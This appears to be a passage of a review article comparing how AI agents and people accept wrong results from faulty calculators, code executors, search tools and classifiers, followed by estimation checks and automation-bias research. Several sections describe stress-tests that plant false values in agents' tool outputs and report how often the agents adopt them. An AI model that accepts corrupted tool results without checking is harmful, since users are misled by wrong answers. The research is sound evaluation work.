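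Other evidence suggests that models often detect a fault. Nearly all of them called the code executor more often when it was faulty than when it worked. Yang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on three models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The classifier distinguished correct results from wrong ones almost perfectly just after a model received them, even though the model went on to accept both. This doesn't prove that the models recognised the errors, since the classifier may have relied on a superficial cue, such as an unexpected minus sign.

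Across search and the code executor, only 4.2% of the final answers that contained a planted value included a warning that the value might be wrong. Muse Glimmer-30B gave most of these warnings, and the rate for the other 13 models was 1.5%.

### The same number from a user

The models seem to respond to the tool itself as well as to the number it returns. Yang and colleagues also gave six of the models the same wrong results as information from the user and under the heading "Context". The models accepted 40.2% of the wrong results from the code executor, but only 1.8% from the user and 3.8% under the heading. On problems they could solve unaided, they accepted 39.4% from the code executor and 0.2% from the user.

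When the user supplied a correct number, the models answered about 97% of the problems correctly, compared with an average of 86% when they had no help, so they were not simply ignoring the user. They apparently used the number when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong, as one would want them to do with a tool.

The difference did not appear with the other tools. The models accepted 75.4% of the wrong answers from a search, 77.4% of those from a user and 82.7% of those under the heading. For the sub-agent's summaries, all three rates were between 36% and 39%.

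The models may trust a code executor more than a person for arithmetic, but the set-ups differed in more than the source of the number, as Yang and colleagues point out. The agents with a code executor were told to use it and could leave the arithmetic to it. A model that receives a number from a user has no executor, so it is more likely to do the calculation itself and have its own answer to compare with the user's. For a search question or an unfamiliar paper, more thought cannot produce an independent answer, which would explain why the source made little difference there. To separate trust from delegation, researchers could give every agent the same tool and instructions and vary only where the wrong number comes from.

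The result also means that a test like Sun and colleagues', which pastes a number into the prompt, may not predict what the same model would do with a live tool.

### Faults that a later call can repair

Yang and colleagues' code executor applied the same factor every time the agent ran its code. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) instead used transient faults in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, an audit of how researchers measure agents' behaviour. Their calculator had a 15% chance of giving a wrong result on each call, so repeating a calculation usually gave the right answer. When it was wrong, whole numbers were off by one or two or had two neighbouring digits swapped, and other numbers were off by 5%.

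Eight models used this calculator to solve school-level word problems, with up to 1,000 runs each. Llama-3.1-70B used the wrong value in 63% of the cases where the record showed which value it had used (100 of 159). The other seven did so in 2% to 11% of cases, including Claude Opus 4.8 in 9% (43 of 460) and Claude Sonnet 5 in 11% (42 of 385).

GPT-OSS-120B used 8% of the wrong values in the word problems, although it had accepted 58% of the smaller errors from Yang and colleagues' code executor. The arithmetic was much easier in the word problems, and each repeated calculation had an 85% chance of giving the correct result. GPT-OSS-120B repeated 270 of its 413 faulty calculations. The 8% and 58% figures also measure slightly different things, since one counts individual faults and the other counts final answers.

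Many models corrected the calculator without repeating the calculation or commenting on the error. In one run, the calculator gave 5 for 2 × 3 and Opus 4.8 continued with 6. An automatic count found such silent corrections for 57% of the calculator faults in Opus 4.8's runs and 85% of those in Mistral-Large-3's. The count is approximate, because two people who checked a sample confirmed only 75% and 87% of the cases they could decide. The Qwen models, by contrast, expressed doubts and then gave the wrong answer.

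The faults still reduced accuracy. Opus 4.8 solved 94.6% of the problems when the first calculator call in a run was correct and 88.0% when it was wrong. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 77.4% and 23.6%.

Adeniji and colleagues compared first calls because an agent that struggles with a problem makes more calls and so encounters more faults. Comparing all runs with a fault to all runs without one would therefore confuse the effect of the faults with the problem's difficulty. For the model Nemotron-3-Ultra, that comparison would have shown a loss of 26 percentage points instead of 8.

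Agents recovered even more often in *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a 2026 workshop paper by Avni Mittal. Mittal took runs in which an agent had correctly answered a question by looking up several facts, replaced one lookup result that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue from there. The replacements were of six kinds. Across 3,175 altered runs with three models, the agents still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of judged runs. In 54.8% of judged runs, or more than six in ten of the recoveries, they did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong.

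The design probably explains much of this success. Only one result was wrong, and every later tool call returned unaltered results, so an agent could come across the correct fact without ever doubting the false one. The experiment also used only questions that the agent had already managed to answer. In Yang and colleagues' search test, by contrast, the agents kept finding altered results.

The silent recoveries fit this explanation, as does the finding that agents often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant evidence but usually overlooked errors in fluent text. Depending on the type of change, GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of cases and Llama-3.3-70B in 71% to 78%.

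Agents have less chance to recover when a fault persists. Adeniji and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which persistent misleading feedback could leave an agent worse off than no feedback.

### The same calculator in a chemistry task

Adeniji and colleagues tested five of their models on 280 chemistry questions that required information the models could not work out for themselves. The agents had to look up the energies of molecules and often use the calculator to combine them. Each tool again failed 15% of the time.

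The agents used a wrong energy in 681 of 702 cases (97%). When the first energy they retrieved was wrong, they answered only 2% to 4% of the questions correctly. As with the catalogue that dropped a filter, the agents could not have detected the error from the number alone. A second lookup would usually have returned the correct value, but they tried one after only 2 of 718 faults.

The calculator results are more surprising. These five models used 10.8% of the calculator's wrong results on the word problems, but 63.1% on the chemistry questions. GPT-OSS-120B used 31 of 387 wrong results on the word problems and all 62 on the chemistry questions. Three of the models often repeated a faulty calculation on the word problems, but none ever did so on the chemistry questions.

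Adeniji and colleagues attribute the change to the numbers, which the models could no longer recompute without a tool. An energy in this task might be −46.2465 electronvolts, whereas the word problems involved mostly small whole numbers. Most of the chemistry results were also off by 5%, while the word-problem results were off by one or two.

But difficulty may not be the full explanation. Many of the chemistry questions asked for the difference between two energies, which takes a single subtraction. In Yang and colleagues' test, GPT-OSS-120B accepted only 21% of the wrong results when adding numbers with three decimal places, so it can often catch errors in similar arithmetic. Perhaps it checks less when a calculation is one step in a longer task, or when it can't estimate how large the answer should be. A model's acceptance rate on one task is a poor predictor of its rate on another, even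 when the tool is the same.

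## Do agents accept wrong outputs more often than people?

In the two studies compared here, agents accepted wrong arithmetic less often than students did, but the comparison is indirect because the two groups worked on different problems under different conditions. LaCour and colleagues gave students a calculator that added 15% to its answers, and 79% of them showed no suspicion of the birthday answer and 93% showed none of the tuition answer. Yang and colleagues tested 14 models, which accepted 35.5% of results that were wrong by 1% to 100%. Some of the differences between the studies are large enough to change the conclusion.

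### The closest pairs

The table matches the students' wrong answers with the most similar errors in the agents' code executor. Two student figures in one cell come from Study 2 and Study 3. Some students solved a problem without the calculator, so the table shows the unsuspicious students both as a share of calculator users and as a share of everyone who had the rigged calculator.

| Error | What students saw | No suspicion, share of users | No suspicion, share of all students | Agents' adoption rate |
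|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 instead of 52 | 79% | 62% | 35.5% (errors of 1–100%) |
| Small | 648 instead of 563.83 | 93% | 84% | 35.5% (same errors) |
| Large | 114 instead of 52 | 39%, 45% | 28%, 35% | 24.5% (errors of 101–10,000%) |
| Large | About 1,240 instead of 563.83 | 85%, 70% | 78%, 54% | 24.5% (same errors) |
| Wrong sign | −63 instead of 63 | 42%, 61% | 25%, 38% | 14.7% (sign flipped, size off by 1–100%) |

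The share of all students is the better comparison for the agents' rate, because Yang and colleagues count every run with the code executor, including the few in which the agent received no result.

The agents have the lower rate in every row, but the comparison in the first four rows favors them. Half of the wrong results they saw also had a flipped sign, which made the error easier to spot, while the students' small and large errors all had the correct sign. When the sign was correct, agents accepted 56.3% of the small errors, and 50.9% on problems they could solve without the tool. That is not far below the 62% of all students who accepted the birthday answer of 60.

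Flipped signs could account for the whole difference on large errors. If agents accepted none of the large errors with a flipped sign, they must have accepted 49% of the others to average 24.5%, which is more than the share of students who accepted 114. Most of the large errors shown to agents were also much larger than the students' 114, which is only 2.2 times the correct answer.

The agents compare better with the students when the type of calculation is matched. The agents' closest counterpart to the birthday subtraction is addition, because Yang and colleagues gave each number in a sum a random sign, so about half of the sums were subtractions. Agents accepted 20.5% of the small errors in addition when the sign was correct, about a third of the students' rate. In multiplication they accepted 64.4%.

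The same figures match more closely for −9 × −7. Agents accepted 42.7% of all small errors in multiplication, and half of these had a flipped sign, so they must have accepted about 21% of the flipped ones. Between 25% and 38% of all students accepted −63. The agents had an extra clue because the size of their result was wrong as well as its sign. However, their numbers had up to three decimal places, while 9 × 7 is in the times tables.

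### Differences in measurement

The student rates probably understate acceptance, because students who re-checked a wrong answer and then entered it count as suspicious, while agents that did the same would count as accepting the error. The true acceptance rate for the answer 60 could therefore be anywhere from 79% to nearly all users. For 114, the range starts at 39% and is too wide to be very useful.

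Scoring the agents by the students' rule would lower their rate of accepting wrong outputs and widen the gap in the agents' favour, because nearly all the models called the code executor more often when it was faulty. Some of those extra calls would count as re-checks even if the agent then gave the wrong answer.

Unaided ability is harder to allow for. The models solved 85% of the arithmetic problems without a tool, but LaCour and colleagues did not measure how many students could do the target problems unaided. A student who cannot do a subtraction is less likely to notice a wrong answer, so some of the 79% may not have had a better answer of their own.

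If 20 in every 100 calculator users could not subtract 1942 from 1994, and all 20 were among the 79 who showed no suspicion, then 59 of the 80 who could do it, or 74%, would still have shown none. That is well above the agents' rate for sums. The same conclusion does not follow for the tuition problem. If 90 in 100 users could not divide 6,766 by 12 in their heads, as few as 3 of the other 10 might have shown no suspicion.

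Agents and students both rarely distrusted correct outputs, at least on these problems. Six of the models answered 99.8% of the problems correctly when the code executor worked, and students hardly ever re-checked a calculator that worked. The agents' lower acceptance of wrong outputs therefore does not come from a general tendency to reject what a tool returns.

The agents' instructions may have made them more compliant than the students, who were free to ignore the calculator. The agents were prompted to "use the tool to solve the problem", which an agent could take to mean that it should report whatever the tool returned.

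The students and agents also had different experience with the tool. The calculator gave students two correct answers before the first wrong one, and they had seen several errors by the last problem. The agents started each problem with no memory of earlier ones, and the first successful result they received was wrong. They had seen nothing to suggest that the tool was reliable, so any trust they placed in it came from their training or the prompt.

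### The choice of model and tool

Acceptance rates vary so widely around the average for agents that the comparison with people depends on which models are tested. When errors were small and had the correct sign, Muse Glimmer-30B accepted 6.9% of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash 16.7%, GPT-OSS-120B 78.9% and Qwen3-30B 88.2%. The first two rates are far below the students' rate, while the last two are close to it. When the sign was flipped, GPT-5.4-nano accepted 43.8% of the errors, more than the 42% of calculator users who let −63 pass in Study 2, while Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemma-4-31B accepted none.

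Yang and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 32.3% to 39.0% for the average of 35.5%. The interval accounts for variation in the test problems but not in the choice of models. Four of the 14 models are from the GPT family, and without them the average falls to 27.6%. A general claim about agents therefore depends more on which models the researchers chose than a claim about 120 students depends on any one student. An average over models also can't represent the agent that a particular company uses.

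The models accepted 68.0% of the plausible wrong answers from web search, and 56.4% even on questions they could answer without searching. Models that rejected most arithmetic errors still accepted many search errors. Muse Glimmer-30B accepted 4.9% of the small errors from the code executor but 67.7% of the plausible errors from search. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the rates were 8.3% and 41.1%, and its search rate was the lowest among the 14 models.

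The calculator experiments cannot show whether people would do better with altered search results. People can catch a bad calculation with a rough estimate, but they can't check a name that way. They may also know which websites they trust, and the altered results kept the original web domains, so a person might make the reasonable mistake of accepting a false answer that seemed to come from a good source.

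### Failing to notice and noticing without acting

Students and agents also seem to fail in different ways. Most students who accepted the smaller errors showed no sign of noticing them. They did not retype the problem, and hardly any student in Study 1 mentioned a suspicion afterwards. Some may have had doubts they did not mention, but there is no evidence that many did.

The two Qwen reasoning models, by contrast, usually mentioned a conflict before giving the wrong answer. Qwen3-30B accepted a small error from the code executor without mentioning any conflict in only 5% of its runs, and Qwen3-235B did so in less than 1%. Some of the remarks counted as mentioning a conflict concerned only rounding, so the true shares of unnoticed errors may be higher, but they would have to be many times higher to match the students'.

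Doubts were less common in search, where a model has less to check a result against. In runs where the model accepted a plausible wrong answer, its reasoning mentioned a conflict 50% of the time for Qwen3-30B and 59% for Qwen3-235B, and mentioned the correct answer only 18% and 29% of the time. Failing to notice errors may therefore be a larger part of the problem in search, even for models that usually notice arithmetic errors.

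Other models may fail for a reason closer to the students'. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how four small language models (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters) judge whether a worked solution is correct. Each solution added two single-digit numbers and then stated an answer. The researchers put an error either in the sum or in the final answer, as in "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." They also made a matching version with no error.

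Models got credit for a pair only if they rejected the faulty version and accepted the correct one. Qwen2.5-1.5B did so for about 60% of the pairs, its mathematics-specialised version for 99%, and the other two models for between 86% and 90%. Even the weaker models could often spot these errors, so Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the parts of each model that detected them.

To find out which connections inside a language model matter, researchers can run it on two versions of a text, copy some internal values from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. Using a faster approximation of this method, Bertolazzi and colleagues found that all four models relied heavily on "consistency heads", components that check whether the numbers in the solution match each other.

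A check for matching numbers would miss the error in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", because the two numbers match although both are wrong. It would also miss the error when an agent copies a wrong tool return into its answer, because those numbers match too.

The models checked the solution in their middle layers but did most of the addition in higher layers, so the correct sum was not fully available for the check. Adding internal values from higher layers to lower ones made the models much better at detecting errors. This result supports this explanation because the change supplied the missing information without teaching the models any new arithmetic.

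The finding offers a possible explanation for why a model that can do a sum might still miss an error in it. It does not explain the Qwen runs in which the correct value appeared in the written reasoning. Once a model has written a number, every layer can use it to produce the next words, so those models needed a better way to choose between the two numbers. The study also covered only small models and single-digit sums, and the same order of processing may not hold in the larger models that developers use as agents.

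Agents may choose the tool's number because they prefer results from software. Bo, Mok and Anderson, in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, tested eight models in mid-2024. They first asked the models to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm on 27 tasks, from 1 to 100. Every model rated the human experts higher on average, by between 5 and 31 points. People in an earlier study also preferred the human on 77% of the tasks.

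The models behaved differently when they had to choose. Bo and colleagues showed them ten predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes, and asked them to bet on one of the two for the next case. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The algorithm was the better predictor in half of the trials, so a model that always chose the better one would have bet on the algorithm 50% of the time. Across the models, the share of bets on the algorithm reached about 70% for predicting students' performance and for predicting whether offenders would reoffend. Five of the eight models picked the better predictor significantly more often when it was the algorithm, on all six tasks.

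Models that rate people as more trustworthy can therefore still bet on an algorithm with a worse record. The difference may come partly from the questions, because the models saw performance records only when betting. Choosing whom to rely on is also a different task from judging a result already received. But the bets fit the finding that models accepted far more wrong numbers from a code executor than from a user, and they are a reason not to rely on an agent's stated trust. The models tested are too old for the sizes of these preferences to be a guide to current models.

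### Deferring to a tool that is often wrong

In the experiments with rigged tools, the agent could usually have worked out the correct result itself. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, studied a harder case, in which the tool made its own mistakes and the agent was usually less accurate than the tool. Agents had to assign each scientific paper to one of 40 subject categories. They could read the paper's title and abstract and consult a graph neural network, which predicted the category from the paper's text and its citation links to other papers.

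The agent built on Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as the network in 97.6% to 99.2% of cases, depending on how many of a paper's neighbours in the citation graph shared its category. The network was right for 30% of the papers with few such neighbours and 71% of those with many. Among the papers with many, the network was wrong 29% of the time and the agent disagreed with it 0.8% of the time. Even if every disagreement was over a wrong prediction, the agent accepted at least 97% of the wrong predictions in that group (28.2 of 29).

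The closest human case is the mammogram experiment, in which 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, almost the same error rate as the agent faced. Even the least experienced radiologists followed at most 80% of the wrong suggestions, so the agent accepted wrong outputs more often than people did in this comparison.

That does not make its deference unreasonable, because without the tool the same model classified only 16% to 42% of the papers correctly, and it did better by following the network in every group. Wang and Vemuri argue that the model lost accuracy by deferring, because choosing the best available answer for each paper would have raised accuracy by 12 to 22 percentage points. But choosing that answer requires hindsight. When they tried to predict which answer to trust from information available at the time, such as the network's confidence, they recovered only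 one-sixth to one-third of the possible gain.

They also point out that, for papers with many similar neighbours, a simple list of the neighbours' categories led to 81% correct answers, against 71% for the network. However, they gave that list to a separate agent, so the agent that deferred to the network could not consult it.

A clearer failing is that the agent rarely looked for a warning. The network came with an anomaly score, and the agent's instructions explained that a high score meant the prediction was more likely to be wrong. The agent had enough calls to check the score, but in 83% of cases it made one call and stopped. The study does not show how well the score identified errors, so even a careful user might have gained little from checking it.

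Wang and Vemuri conclude that stronger models defer more, because agreement with the network rose from 60% for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to 97% for one with 3 billion and 98% for one with 7 billion. Part of this rise is an improvement, since the smallest model lost accuracy by disagreeing. Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, which come from other developers, agreed with the network in 53% and 60% of cases, so near-total deference may be a feature of the Qwen2.5 models more than of agents in general. Both were also less accurate than the network alone, and disagreeing with a tool is useful only if the agent can tell when to do it.

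### A matched experiment

A fair test would give people and agents the same problems and calculators that accept the same calculations and have the same persistent faults. The problems could include subtractions like the birthday problem, divisions like the tuition problem, and multiplications with negative numbers, each given both as bare numbers and as a word problem. Researchers would vary the size and sign of the error separately, so that some results had only the wrong sign, as −63 did, and others only the wrong size.

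People and agents would first solve the problems without a calculator. The researchers could then calculate the displacement rate for both groups, using only the problems that each participant had solved. People may remember their earlier answers, so they should do the unaided part at least a week earlier, or solve similar problems with different numbers. Agents don't have this difficulty, because each run can start without any record of the last.

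With the tool, both groups would see the same sequence of mostly correct results, with one or two wrong ones. The agent should complete the sequence in a single conversation, so that earlier results stay in the text it works from. If every problem began a new conversation, only the people could learn from the calculator's record. Instructions should also match across the groups. The experiment could order half of each group to use the calculator and only permit the other half to use it, which would show how much of the acceptance comes from obedience.

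Including correct results in the test would measure how often each group wrongly rejects them. Suppose one group accepts 98% of correct results and 50% of wrong ones, while another accepts 70% of correct results and 40% of wrong ones. The second group is worse at telling correct results from wrong ones, because its acceptance rates differ by 30 percentage points, compared with 48 for the first group. Comparing only wrong results would rank the second group higher, because it accepts fewer of them.

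The experiment would need more people than the calculator studies had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 60% and 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula gives

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

Each group would need about 384 separate responses to a fault. If each person saw one wrong result and 80% could solve that problem unaided, the researchers would have to recruit about 480 people. They could run one model 384 times, but the result would apply only to that model, so they should report each model separately.

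Scoring should record the final answer separately from any warning. A participant might enter 60, 52 or another number, or decline to answer, and in each case might or might not mention that the calculator seems wrong. Existing figures on warnings can't be compared. The calculator studies invited feedback from every student, including those who had corrected the error, whereas nobody asked the agents for comments, and their warnings were counted only in answers that contained a planted error. A neutral box for remarks beside every answer would give both groups the same chance to report a fault without suggesting that there was one.

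## Estimation and checking habits that help people

A check that takes a few seconds and needs no second tool would expose most of the wrong answers in the calculator experiments. Such a check works because it gives the user information about the correct answer that does not come from the display. A reminder to be careful does not provide that information, although it may prompt the user to look for it.

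### Size, bounds and rounding

LaCour and colleagues' calculator gave 648 as the answer to 6,766 ÷ 12. A user can check this by multiplying back. Since 12 × 500 is 6,000 and 12 × 600 is 7,200, the answer must be between 500 and 600, so 648 is too large.

The check uses 7,200 because it is close to 6,766 and divides easily by 12. Teachers call such pairs of numbers "compatible". Craghead gives the example of 3,388 ÷ 7, which is awkward to estimate as 3,400 ÷ 7 but easy as 3,500 ÷ 7, or 500. The exact answer is 484.

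Ordinary rounding does much worse on the tuition problem. A student who rounds each number to its first digit gets 7,000 ÷ 10 = 700. The wrong answer, 648, is closer to 700 than the right one, 563.83, so the estimate makes the wrong answer look right. Most of the overestimate comes from rounding 12 down to 10, which alone makes the result 20% too large.

Rounding to one digit can be even further off in multiplication. For example, 15 × 15 is 225, but the rounded estimate, 20 × 20, is 400. A user who relies on this method should therefore suspect only displays that are wrong by a factor of two or more, and would miss a result that is 15% too high.

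An estimate is more useful when people keep track of which way they rounded. *Estimation techniques for arithmetic* (Levin, 1981) describes estimating 589 × 49.3 as 600 × 50 = 30,000, then adjusting down to about 29,000. The exact product is 29,037.7. Because both numbers were rounded up, 30,000 is also an upper bound, so any calculator answer above it must be wrong.

Rounding both numbers down and then both up gives a range for their product. For 465 × 87, Craghead's range runs from 400 × 80 = 32,000 to 500 × 90 = 45,000. The exact product is 40,455, so an answer could be 20% too low or 11% too high and still fall within the range. An answer 15% too high would be about 46,500, just above the range. Rounding only 87 narrows the range to between 37,200 and 41,850, but 465 × 80 and 465 × 90 are harder to work out mentally.

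Bounding each number by a power of ten is enough to catch the largest errors. Levin's example is 0.0034 × 64,534. The first number is below 0.01 and the second is below 100,000, so the product must be below 1,000. If the calculator shows 2194.156, which has the right digits but the decimal point one place too far right, the user has probably mistyped something.

A general fact about an operation can also set a bound on the answer. For example, half of 0.9 must be less than 0.9, so 0.5 × 0.9 cannot be 3.45.

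### Signs, last digits, units and nines

None of these size checks would catch −63 as the answer to −9 × −7, because the size is right. To notice the error, the user has to remember that the product of two negative numbers is positive. Checking the sign takes almost no time, but it catches only sign errors.

Checking the last digit can catch errors that are too small for a rough estimate to reveal. The answer to the birthday subtraction must end in 2, which rules out both 60 and 114. A student who checked only that the difference between two even numbers is even would have accepted 60, because 0 is even. LaCour and colleagues mistakenly describe 60 as breaking a rule because it ends in 0 "rather than an even number". A multiple of 5 must end in 0 or 5, which rules out the 21 that Sun and colleagues' broken calculator could return for (2 + 3) × 5. These checks need an exact result, so they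 don't help with a rounded quotient such as 563.83.

Checking the units can reveal a missing step. A teacher writing for Education Week (2010) asked students for the distance from third base to first base on a baseball field, where neighbouring bases are 90 feet apart. By Pythagoras' theorem, the square of the distance is 90² + 90² = 16,200. The students forgot to take the square root and accepted 16,200 feet, which is about three miles. When the teacher compared this figure with the 90 feet from third base to home plate, some of them objected, and within a minute or two they had corrected it to 127 feet without further help. Checking the units would also have exposed the error, because multiplying feet by feet gives square feet, which cannot measure a distance. But a units check can't catch a wrong number in the right units, such as 172 feet instead of 127.

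Casting out nines is an old check for exact arithmetic. The user adds the digits of each number, repeats this until one digit remains, and counts a 9 as 0. The result is the number's remainder after division by 9, because every power of ten leaves a remainder of 1. Remainders can be added and multiplied like the numbers they come from, so the remainder of a product must match the product of the remainders, once that is reduced the same way.

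For 465 × 87, the digits of each number add up to 15 and then to 6. Since 6 × 6 = 36, whose digits add up to 9, the digits of the product should also reduce to 9. The digits of 40,455 add up to 18 and then to 9, so it passes. If the calculator showed 40,855, the digits would add up to 22 and then to 4, and the user would know that something was wrong.

A randomly chosen wrong number has a one-in-nine chance of passing the casting-out-nines test. Some ordinary mistakes, such as swapping two digits or misplacing the decimal point, always pass because they leave the digit sum unchanged. Sun and colleagues' calculator could return 205 instead of 25 for 5 × 5, and the digits of both numbers add up to 7. A rough size estimate catches that error, since 5 × 5 is nowhere near 200. A related method, casting out elevens, alternately adds and subtracts the digits, and it catches a swap of two different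 neighbouring digits.

The table applies four checks to these wrong answers. "Size" means a rough estimate or an easy bound.

| Calculation | Correct | Shown | Size | Sign | Last digit | Casting out nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 60 | Misses | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648 | Catches | Misses | Not usable | Not usable |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | Catches | Misses | Misses | Catches |
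| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | Misses | Catches | Misses | Misses |
| (2 + 3) × 5 | 25 | 21 | Misses | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| (2 + 3) × 5 | 25 | 205 | Catches | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| 0.0034 × 64,534 | 219.4156 | 2194.156 | Catches | Misses | Misses | Misses |

A tighter bound would catch some of the errors that a rough check of the answer's size misses. In the birthday problem, 1994 − 1940 is 54, so the answer must be below 54. But tightening the bound takes more and more effort, until the user is doing the whole calculation.

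An error can also get past all four checks. Suppose the calculator swaps two digits of 40,455 and shows 44,055. The result is positive, lies within Craghead's range, ends in 5 as it should, and has the same digit sum as the correct product.

When a calculation has to be exact, Levin recommends repeating it in reciprocal form, such as checking a product by division. If two swapped digits make the product of 465 and 87 appear as 44,055 instead of 40,455, dividing by 87 gives about 506 instead of 465. This check is more informative than typing the same calculation twice, but it can still fail if the same faulty tool does both calculations. LaCour and colleagues programmed their calculator to reverse the sign of any answer it gave during the −9 × −7 problem. A student who saw −63 and divided it by −7 as a check should have got 9. The calculator would have shown −9, the number the student started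 with, which would have seemed to confirm the wrong answer.

### What a check costs

Suppose a rough estimate takes five seconds and a calculator is wrong once in 1,000 calculations. Checking 1,000 results takes about 83 minutes and finds at most one error, which is worth the time for a payroll but not for most homework. If typing mistakes raise the error rate to one in 100, the same 83 minutes can find up to ten errors. People can therefore reasonably check only large payments or long calculations.

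Checking the sign or last digit of a result takes less time than estimating it, but casting out nines takes more, because the user has to add the digits of every number involved and may make a mistake in any of those additions.

Such slips are the main source of false distrust with exact checks, since a correct result always passes a correctly applied bound or digit rule. Rounding can cause false distrust even without a slip, because the estimate is expected to differ from the right answer. A user who rejected every display more than 10% away from a one-digit estimate would reject 563.83 for the tuition problem and accept 648.

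### Whether people estimate unprompted

LaCour and colleagues note that most accounts of mathematical problem solving, including George Pólya's *How to Solve It* (1945), have a stage for reviewing the result. Students seem to skip this stage. They also rarely estimate the answer first, according to LaCour and colleagues, who cite a teaching experiment on estimation with sixth-graders (De Corte and Somers, 1982).

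Craghead cites surveys in which more than 80% of adults' uses of mathematics involved estimation, such as working out a tip or comparing prices. In those situations the estimate replaces an exact calculation, so the need for one is less obvious when a screen already shows an exact-looking number.

In several studies that Craghead reviews, many students computed the exact answer and then rounded it, even though researchers had explicitly asked for an estimate. Andrews (2021) quotes a definition of computational estimation as guessing an answer "without or before actually doing the calculation". An estimate has to come first to serve as a check, because a student who rounds 648 to "about 650" learns nothing about whether 648 is right. To prevent students from calculating first, test designers allow only a few seconds per question, which also gives some idea of how quickly a practised estimator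 can work.

Lack of skill is part of the problem. In American national assessments from the early 1980s or before, only 24% of thirteen-year-olds picked the best estimate of 12/13 + 7/8 from a list, although both fractions are close to 1, so their sum is close to 2. Random guessing among four options would do about as well. Only 21% picked the right estimate of 3.04 × 5.3.

Catching a gross error requires much less skill than these questions suggest. *Solving Math Problems Approximately* describes an experiment in which fourth-graders, sixth-graders and college students judged the result of a calculation against a reference number. The college students were more accurate than the children only when the reference number was close to the exact answer. They mostly calculated approximately, whereas the fourth-graders mostly relied on a sense of magnitude, which is faster and takes less attention.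 This suggests that many people who accept a wildly wrong display could have rejected it if asked whether it was too large, a question LaCour and colleagues did not ask their students.

### Whether teaching estimation works

Craghead reports that few students develop specific estimation strategies unless someone teaches them. In a 1987 study by Schoen, Blume and Hart, about 70% of sixth- and eighth-graders used only rounding, which fails badly on the tuition problem. Good estimators, however, told researchers that they had picked up the skill on their own because they needed it.

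Teaching improves performance on estimation tests. Reys and colleagues wrote estimation lessons for the middle grades and found that students improved significantly when they learned strategies other than rounding. *Estimation exposed*, an account of classroom work in New Zealand, describes students who at first thought estimation meant rounding but quickly learned more.

These results concern students' ability to estimate when asked. They don't show that students will check a calculator without a reminder, or that they would believe their own estimates if they did. The good estimators of 1980 usually didn't believe theirs. A course that teaches only how to estimate doesn't teach students what to do when the display contradicts their estimate.

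Students who know how accurate their method is can answer that question. *Bestimation*, teaching material that Newmarch, Rhodes and Cohen (2007) wrote for adult classes, could give learners practice in comparing their estimates with a display, because its games have them estimate mentally and use the calculator mainly as a backup. However, it does not report a trial.

Attaching numbers to a familiar situation may also help, as the effect of concrete wording on suspicion suggests. LaCour and colleagues advise teachers to start with concrete problems but move on to abstract ones, since students eventually have to manage without a familiar context. To test any of these lessons, researchers would have to return weeks later with a rigged calculator and not mention checking.

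### Instructions to verify and a second person

Automation researchers have tested the remedies that organisations usually try, such as telling staff to check, displaying a reminder or adding a colleague. In the second experiment in Skitka's report to NASA, 144 students each flew four simulated flights, with 48 students working alone and 96 in pairs. The panel of automated instructions again made mistakes that students could detect by checking the map or gauges.

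The researchers gave each crew one of three kinds of training. They told some crews that they could verify the panel's instructions and others that they must. They told the rest to verify everything, warned them that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, and explained omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. For half of the crews, the panel showed the word "Verify" with every instruction.

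| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 | 64% |
| Must verify | 3.31 | 55% |
| Must verify, with an explanation of the errors | 2.59 | 43% |

The explanation significantly reduced commission errors compared with either of the other kinds of training. Neither the order to verify nor the word on the screen had a detectable effect on its own. None of the measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

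A warning that appears with every instruction doesn't help the user tell right instructions from wrong ones. The explanation of the errors didn't either, but it described what a failure would look like and where students could look for evidence of it. The students flew soon after their training, so the experiment cannot show whether the benefit would last for months. Some of the improvement could also have come from a general distrust of the panel, which would have led students to reject correct instructions too, and Skitka doesn't report how often each group did so.

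Adding a second person made no detectable difference to either kind of error, so the pairs did not behave like two independent checkers. If one person follows 54% of wrong instructions, the average in this experiment, two people judging independently would both follow a given wrong instruction only about 29% of the time (0.54²). If either could stop the other, the pair would follow fewer than two of the six.

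Independence was unlikely in this setup. Both members watched the same panel, and only the "pilot" pressed the buttons. The "co-pilot" shared responsibility for monitoring but also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Sharing the task may also have reduced their effort. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which groups made more than twice as many errors as individuals when trying to spot brief flashes on a screen.

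A colleague who had read only the gauges, without seeing the panel, might have been more useful than the co-pilot in Skitka's experiment. The experiment did not test that arrangement, which would require a second person's full attention. Herndon checked Reinhart and Rogoff's averages in a similar way, by recalculating them himself. A reviewer who only reads through the finished table is closer to Skitka's co-pilot.

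### Accountability

People may check more carefully when they expect to justify their performance to someone else. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins cites this experiment in a thesis on accountability and automation as evidence that accountability can improve performance.

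The effect did not carry over to professionals. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on airline pilots in their simulator study, it made no significant difference to performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more often, whichever group they were in. This is weaker evidence that accountability helps, because conscientiousness may explain both the feeling and the checking.

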